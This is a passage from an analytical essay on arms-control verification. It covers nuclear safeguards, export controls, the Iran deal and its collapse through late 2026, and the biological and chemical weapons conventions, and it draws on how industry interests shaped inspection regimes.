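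Measurement error grows with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Accounting alone therefore cannot safeguard a large commercial plant. Inspectors also use seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container between visits, and cameras, which record what moves.

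How often inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Agency cannot punish states itself.

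These methods track only what a state declares, and Iraq exploited this. Inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s while it tried to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

In 1997 the Agency's board approved a stronger model, the Additional Protocol. Adoption is voluntary, but a state that adopts it also declares uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal past enrichment. A state may use managed access to hide commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

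*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the original safeguards and of those strengthened by the Additional Protocol. The original safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, although other governments discovered the programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there are few known attempts to cheat and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Baker also lists commercial secrecy, national competitiveness, cost and military security among the pressures on negotiators.

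### Exporters and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave buyers a claim to nuclear technology, and exporters were keen to sell it. A reactor contract could keep a factory busy for years, and a supplier that demanded strict conditions might lose the order to a less demanding competitor.

On 18 May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully.

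The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which met secretly in London from 1975 and agreed on common guidelines, published in 1978. The sellers set these export controls among themselves, and the buyers have no say. Common rules also protected the stricter exporters, because a customer they turned away could no longer simply go to a laxer competitor.

Exporters' commercial interests weakened the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. France had contracts for reprocessing plants with Pakistan and South Korea. The United States wanted suppliers to stop such sales, but in the group's guidelines they agreed only to exercise "restraint". France and West Germany also resisted a rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, not only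 the imported ones. American pressure helped end both French deals, but the group did not adopt the broader rule until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

India therefore spent decades cut off from most foreign reactors and fuel. It remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as do Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years*.

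In 2005 the United States offered to end this isolation. India would place 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but it could keep its weapons and leave the other eight reactors uninspected. The Bush administration argued that India had not spread nuclear technology to others, that some inspection was better than none, and that nuclear power would reduce India's use of coal. It also wanted India as a partner against China, and American companies hoped for reactor orders.

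Opponents replied that the exemption would reward a state for staying outside the treaty. India was short of uranium, so every tonne it imported for power stations would free a tonne of its own for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest for conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. On 6 September 2008 the group, which decides by consensus, granted the exemption without that condition. India had by then restated its moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States had lobbied the remaining doubters.

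India thus regained the income from civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. States that had renounced nuclear weapons in return for that trade could reasonably feel that they had given up more for the same access. The expected American sales came slowly, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident, but India did obtain foreign uranium.

### How close civilian fuel brings a state to a bomb

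Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Reactor fuel may sound far from a bomb, but most of the effort of enrichment comes at the beginning, when a plant has to process a great deal of unwanted material. Engineers measure the effort with this formula:

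work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses of enriched product, depleted waste and original uranium, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste. The Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb.

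| Enrichment | Typical use | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 3,500 kg | 0 |
| 3.67% | Power reactor fuel | 680 kg | 59% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 125 kg | 89% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 42 kg | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 28 kg | 100% |

A country that legally stocks enough reactor fuel has therefore done more than half of the work. Japan separates plutonium from used fuel and has over 8 tonnes of it at home and far more in Britain and France. By the Agency's measure, the domestic stock alone is enough for about a thousand bombs. Japan has accepted the Additional Protocol, and there is no sign that it is building bombs.

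The Non-Proliferation Treaty protected income from the civilian nuclear industry by permitting the industry under inspection, but this also let members come close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Inspectors can warn other governments that a member is taking the remaining steps, but inspection does not make those steps take longer. A member can also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor that inspectors had once monitored.

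Most members have not used the opportunity, although statistical studies disagree on how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. Banning enrichment and reprocessing might also have kept West Germany and Japan from ever joining, and the Agency would then have had no right to inspect all their plants.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran negotiated over how close its nuclear programme could come to being able to produce a weapon, a question the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves open. In July 2015 it accepted temporary limits on the programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The limits took effect in January 2016.

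| Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| About 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, of some 19,000 installed before the deal | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process | 15 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | 15 years |
| No separation of plutonium, and a redesigned reactor at Arak | 15 years for separation; permanent for the redesign |
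| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The permitted stock contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what the Agency counts as enough for a bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

In return, Iran recovered access to oil markets, international banking and about $100 billion in frozen assets. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could spend about half of that, because it owed or had committed the rest. Oil exports rose by roughly a million barrels a day, worth about $18 billion a year at $50 a barrel.

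Iran openly traded nuclear capability for wealth, but little of that wealth came from nuclear power. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, ran on Russian fuel, so its centrifuges earned almost nothing. Iran still refused to give them up completely. It valued enrichment as a right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a source of prestige and probably a way to keep the option of building a weapon. The case supports the view that a state will limit a dual-use technology if refusal costs it enough other income. It is weak evidence about what a state would accept if the income came from the technology itself.

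### How the agreement collapsed

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that President Trump objected that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. The Agency had been reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran kept to the limits for another year. It began to exceed them in July 2019, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Kleine Zeitung's *IAEA bringt Iran im Atomstreit vor UNO-Sicherheitsrat* describes Iran's growing restrictions on inspectors as a reaction to the American withdrawal.

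Granting sanctions relief in stages had protected the United States against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no protection against an American president who ended the relief. Iran's concessions also proved reversible, because it could reinstall centrifuges and its engineers had kept their knowledge.

On 12 June 2025 the Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed for years to explain traces of undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. In September Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. The sanctions then came back into force, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran cancelled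 the Cairo agreement in November, according to the text of an Agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, after talks in Switzerland, the United States announced that Iran would invite inspectors back (South China Morning Post, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Two days later an Iranian diplomat said inspections would have to wait for a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026).

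On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. New penalties are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

### Iran at the end of 2026

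In late November 2026, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where its most highly enriched uranium was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) last verified the stock before the 2025 strikes, when it was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. In its report of 13 November, as Tabnak published it, the IAEA could not confirm the size of the stock or rule out diversion. Bushehr was the only plant inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

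Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi refused on 15 November to open the bombed sites until the war ended for good and the other side met Iran's conditions. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suggested that the Agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the Agency's purpose, an accurate account of the damage would help anyone planning another strike, so the bombing made ordinary accounting for nuclear material a military risk for Iran. A government that wanted to hide the uranium would make the same argument, and Iran's refusal does not show which motive is stronger.

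Money is still part of the negotiations. Kommersant's *Al Arabiya* (2026), which summarises claims by the television channel's unnamed sources, described a possible deal on 9 November. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and dilute its stock of 60 per cent uranium, and under a larger agreement the United States would release $6–9 billion in frozen assets. Less than two weeks later the channel reported a deadlock. According to the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az, which relayed the report, Washington wanted a plan to eliminate the stock and a written promise not to resume enrichment, while Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. The two accounts of the American position are hard to reconcile, so neither is firm evidence of what was on offer.

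Iran also has leverage that it did not use in 2015. It offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and begin talks on a final agreement if the United States first meets its demands. These include an end to the American naval blockade, sanctions relief and access to frozen assets, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. Shipping through the strait was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level in mid-November. Trump said he doubted that Iran would make a deal and threatened further strikes, Sky News Arabia reported.

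### The 2026 Review Conference

The war also dominated the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members hold every five years. The conference, in New York, ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three in a row had never failed before.

The sharpest dispute was over the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" in the draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), citing diplomats, report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected plants. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

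Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional issue and argues that such conferences should not focus on them. But Viet said that more than one section caused difficulties. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the first draft mentioned a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs, and that the final version mentioned neither. That version would have given countries without nuclear weapons little beyond a call for dialogue.

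Members disagreed much less about the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which they continued to support in general terms. They argued over whether Iran had abused its right to peaceful use, and whether a country that submits its plants to inspection can expect others not to bomb them.

The American delegate said the review process might have stopped being relevant with this conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the conference's failure did not change any member's legal obligations. Members agreed to meet again in 2031.

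## Negotiations over biological and chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the amount against a plant's records. This method does not work for germs, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. Governments have completely banned both biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical ban provides for inspections of commercial plants. Vaynman and Volpe rate both technologies as widely used in the civilian economy, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, so those ratings alone do not explain the difference in inspections.

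### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He limited American research on biological weapons to defences such as immunisation. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use them first.

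Officials had other reasons that he did not mention. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders had little use for germs that acted slowly and drifted with the wind. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to build, and American research might show them how. A worldwide ban would therefore do little harm to American security and would deny weaker states an inexpensive way to threaten the United States. Maurer describes this kind of advantage in his work on the purposes of arms control.

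The renunciation cost almost no civilian income because government laboratories and arsenals made the weapons and no company sold them. The modern biotechnology industry did not exist yet. Scientists first moved genes between species in the early 1970s, and Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialize the technique, opened in 1976. Vaccine makers and brewers used some of the same equipment, but they could continue their work unchanged.

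### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1969, with United Nations investigations if a country claimed to have been attacked. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty. It dropped this demand in 1971, and the final text left out Britain's investigation procedure. A country in the treaty that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an inquiry.

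Western governments accepted these terms because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that inspectors would probably miss them. The United States had already given up its own, so joining required no further disarmament. It relied on domestic supervision to ensure its compliance. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger ordered a committee of senior officials to review the country's biological research every year.

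Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This rule protects medicine and industry, but an inspector would have to judge why a laboratory has an organism, which is harder than identifying it. Article X encourages members to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear power.

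The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that also made vaccines and drugs and so had a plausible reason to own fermenters and study dangerous germs. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

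Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin later admitted that it had continued throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Some Soviet scientists said afterwards that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show them that it had ended its own programme.

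Inspections might not have settled the matter. In January 1991 British and American specialists toured four Biopreparat sites. Pasechnik had already told them what to look for, and they saw chambers for testing germs in the air and far more production capacity than seemed necessary. Their hosts said the work was defensive. The visits strengthened the specialists' suspicions, but a confession came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

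In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. In 1994 Russian teams visited plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, but the arrangement broke down over access to military laboratories. By then, American drug companies had experienced foreign inspections brought about by a dispute between governments.

### What the verification protocol required

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention met several times a year in Geneva to negotiate a legally binding protocol on compliance. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reported that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a 210-page compromise text in March 2001.

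Every year, each member would have declared its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and some other sites that handled dangerous organisms. A new international organisation would have picked some of these sites at random for short visits, announced two weeks ahead. The host country would have decided how much the visitors saw. A member that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation of a particular site or an unusual disease outbreak.

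Supporters hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would leave a government unsure whether it could keep a weapons programme secret. They did not expect short visits to uncover a well-hidden weapon, but a visit could, for example, reveal equipment that did not match a site's declaration, and other governments would then know where to direct their spies.

Sceptics doubted that visitors could tell weapons sites from legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 sites with suitable equipment and makes weapons at one of them, and that visitors would find something suspicious at 80 per cent of weapons sites but also at 10 per cent of legitimate ones. If they visited all 200, they would suspect about 20 legitimate sites, and the chance that a suspected site made weapons would be only about 4 per cent. Governments that receive many false alarms either learn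 to ignore them or accuse innocent countries.

In the 1990s several governments held practice visits. Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine factory. The organisers mostly concluded that inspectors could learn whether a site's work matched its declaration without learning trade secrets. The visits were a reasonable test of whether a company could protect its secrets, but they showed little about whether inspectors would detect cheating, because the hosts had volunteered and had nothing to hide.

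### What the drug companies feared

A drug company may spend years finding the right strain of a micro-organism and the conditions in which it grows best. Patents often do not cover this knowledge, so the company keeps it secret. Chemical companies have secret processes too, but a biological sample can reveal more, because a competitor who obtained a few living cells could multiply them and might be able to copy the product.

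The American industry's trade association opposed random visits for this reason. It also worried that neighbours and investors would assume wrongdoing if they heard that weapons inspectors had visited. It was more willing to accept an investigation when there was specific evidence against a site, provided the company could limit what inspectors saw.

To protect companies, the draft protocol let the host control access, kept visits short and required long notice. These rules also gave a state that was cheating time to remove evidence and a right to restrict where inspectors went. American negotiators had asked for some of these restrictions, but their government later complained that the protocol would detect too little.

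### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The Arms Control Association reported that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes". According to the Acronym Institute, Mahley also rejected the idea of a legally binding protocol.

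Wasil and colleagues attribute this decision to concern about proprietary information. That was one of the stated reasons, but several facts suggest it was not decisive. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for tighter limits on visits, as it had before. It had also accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry only four years earlier. European governments, whose drug companies had similar secrets, supported the protocol. The Acronym Institute reports that Belgium, speaking for 26 countries, disputed the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. American companies may have had more to lose or more influence with their government, but commercial secrecy alone does not explain why the United States and Europe disagreed.

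The evidence that military secrets mattered is stronger. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial equipment. The government considered both projects defensive because they would show what an enemy could do, but other countries might have called them violations if the United States had declared them. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason the United States rejected the protocol.

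The United States had the world's largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry, so it would have had to declare and open more than most other members. Its good intelligence agencies also reduced the value of anything it would learn in return. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, US officials judged that inspection would expose a great deal and raise the chance of detection very little. But at a House subcommittee hearing two weeks before the rejection, where Mahley also testified, the retired ambassador James Leonard argued that even an imperfect protocol would make the country safer (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

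Export controls caused a separate dispute. Since 1985 the Australia Group, made up mainly of Western suppliers, has coordinated restrictions on the sale of materials and equipment that could be used for chemical or biological weapons. Iran and several other developing countries argued that these restrictions broke the promise in Article X and wanted the protocol to loosen them. Exporters refused to give up control over their own sales. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American announcement, because some states had always wanted to weaken the convention.

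Pearson, Dando and Sims are more hopeful in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, reporting that over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision in the two days before Mahley spoke. But delegates expected a US refusal, and some told the Acronym Institute that others had rushed to endorse the text to score points against the United States. A country can safely praise an agreement that it expects another to block, so the count probably overstates how many would have signed.

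The change of government in Washington also mattered. The Bush administration took office in January 2001, and CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact* noted that Europeans were already criticising it for rejecting initiatives on climate change and small arms. A different administration might have bargained for longer. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, each of which the nature of the technology made harder to resolve. The record supports this combination of causes better than any single one, although it cannot show how much each contributed.

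### Why the chemical industry supported an inspected ban

The chemical industry was far larger than the biotechnology industry when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet its companies helped to write the rules. American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for practice inspections. In 1989 government and industry representatives met in Canberra, where the companies publicly supported a ban.

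Chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on chemical weapons, because they sold hardly any and the treaty let them go on making ordinary products. Scandal was a bigger risk. Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Western companies had sold it some of the ingredients and equipment. A German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. Governments responded with export controls that differed from country to country, and exporters preferred one set of rules for everyone.

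The convention also penalises countries that stay out. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered a second group with some commercial uses. For a third group, the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals will be used for peaceful purposes. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the country did not join. The Senate approved the treaty that April by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

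The trade penalties gave states a reason to accept the limit, because refusing would put civilian income at risk. Nuclear suppliers had also used trade penalties against India, but only after it had tested a device. The chemical weapons treaty included penalties from the start, so companies could calculate what it would cost them if their government refused to join, and lobby accordingly.

### How chemical inspections work

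The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whatever its name. For inspections, it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Category | Examples | Civilian use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | At most 1 tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
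| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Limited | Declaration above a threshold; inspection of larger plants at 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes at 120 hours' notice |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Large-scale | Declaration and inspection above 200 tonnes a year, at 120 hours' notice |

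The inspection burden is therefore lightest for the chemicals that are traded most. An inspection of a Schedule 3 plant normally lasts no more than a day. For Schedule 3 and other organic plants combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants it has declared, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 of these plants could receive eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 could receive 20.

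Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons planned 241 industrial inspections a year, and about 5,000 plants were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average plant about once every 20 years, although they visit riskier plants more often. Since 1997 they have carried out well over 4,000 industrial inspections and watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons, from its own stockpile, in July 2023.

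Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on that country's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member is publicly known to have made such a demand. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing, and they have often preferred to question one another in private.

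### Managed access in practice

In the early 1980s the United States proposed challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere". As with missile inspections, American officials became less enthusiastic once they considered what foreign inspectors might see at their own bases. Britain then held practice inspections at its military sites and found that staff could hide most secrets and still answer the inspectors' questions. Negotiators adopted this approach, called managed access.

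An inspected site may lock away papers, switch off computers and cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. But if it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. For example, it could let them look through a small gap in the cover over a machine to confirm that the machine is too small to hold a reactor vessel.

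Inspectors can also protect companies' secrets when they test samples. Their instruments can compare a sample with a library of banned and related chemicals and report only the matches. Inspectors then learn whether the sample contains nerve agent, but not the recipe for the company's new pesticide. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle.

This method is harder to use for biological weapons. A peaceful laboratory may have good reason to hold anthrax, so a positive result would prove little. Amounts are also less informative, because germs multiply and nerve agent does not. In ideal conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour could produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day, weighing roughly 280 grams. A country can therefore keep a seed stock of germs in a freezer and grow the rest when it wants them, whereas an army needs tonnes of nerve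 agent for a battle and a large plant to make it.

Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States kept some secrets from inspectors. The U.S. law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that inspectors take no samples out of the country. Both conditions conflict with the treaty or at least weaken it, though no challenge inspection has tested them.

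The convention has not stopped all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but it hid part of its stockpile, and inspectors concluded that its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government cooperated. Syria regained its full rights as a member, and workers destroyed 42 leftover munitions in August 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

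Britain accuses Russia of the gravest violations. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, November 2026) cites the use of Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. These cases involve small quantities or chemicals with permitted uses, which inspections of large factories are poorly suited to find. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), and none openly claims a right to chemical weapons.

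### Whether early limits are easier

States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in about three years, before the biotechnology industry existed, while the chemical weapons ban took more than a decade. This difference is consistent with the idea that industries make limits harder to accept. When negotiators returned to biological weapons in the 1990s, they faced companies with valuable secrets and a trade association to defend them.

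The chemical industry was already rich when it accepted the most intrusive inspections that any civilian industry outside nuclear power has faced. This is strong evidence against the claim that a large industry prevents strict limits. A company's attitude seems to depend less on its size than on whether a rule interferes with its normal business. Chemical companies could keep nearly all of their sales and faced penalties if their country refused to join the treaty. The biological protocol would also have let drug companies keep their sales, but it offered them little in return for allowing site visits.

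The early date of the biological ban may not explain its success. Nixon had already decided that the weapons were of little use, and he would probably have supported a ban even if a biotechnology industry had existed. The Soviet Union had no private industry to protect, and it violated the ban anyway. Acting early also had a drawback. Governments that had not taken the weapons seriously saw no need to pay for verification, and by the time they wanted it, equipment that could be used to make the weapons had spread to thousands of civilian sites.

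The timing claim would be better if it treated bans and inspections separately. States can ban a weapon late if they leave the civilian trade alone. Adding inspections to an old treaty is harder when an industry has since grown without them, because companies then compare inspection with no inspection rather than with a ban on their products. Two treaties are too few to confirm this, especially since they also differ in how well inspections can work.

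### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have recently proposed restraint on mirror bacteria before anyone has made them. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, while the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Making one would probably take at least a decade.

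In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal Science that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might miss reversed ones. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror bacteria. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants without much resistance. Some of the signatories had worked towards making mirror cells but had changed their minds.

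The scientists objected to living mirror cells but not to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. This protected the part of the field most likely to earn money soon.

This proposal fits the view that restraint is easiest before an industry exists. No company sells mirror bacteria, and few researchers would have to stop their work. But the proposal is a voluntary appeal, not an agreement between states, and no government has yet had to give up a valuable use. Mirror bacteria would also endanger whoever released them, as Nixon thought germ weapons would, so a country would lose little military advantage by renouncing them.

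An earlier pause in genetic research shows that such restraint can change once a technology becomes useful. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Governments relaxed these rules as the feared accidents did not happen, and the biotechnology industry then grew from the research that the biologists had briefly suspended.

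### The Biological Weapons Convention at the end of 2026

After the American rejection, members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not seriously discuss verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result.

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But the White House published no plan. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December, American officials suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports,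 flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

Software might help inspectors decide where to look by comparing published research, purchases and declarations. Inspectors could not use it to determine a fermenter's purpose if the records were consistent with making either a vaccine or a weapon. Better analysis could also expose more secrets from the same declarations. Daley raises this concern about monitoring AI development, and it applies equally to a drug company that reports its equipment and output every year. Fluegel agrees that AI cannot solve the verification problem alone, but he thinks that if the United States could export its AI tools to other members, the administration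 would have a commercial reason to support a treaty it might otherwise neglect.

The old disagreements have returned in the working group. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 members were still divided over whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft. Importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, but exporting countries insisted on deciding for themselves. Iran, whose nuclear sites had been bombed, submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

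By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, up from about 75 per cent in February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The later figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the remaining passages were the most contentious and the agreed ones lapse unless members adopt the whole report. An earlier draft, which The Trench describes, would only have created another group to develop verification measures. Even if members adopted the report, the convention would therefore have no inspectors for years.

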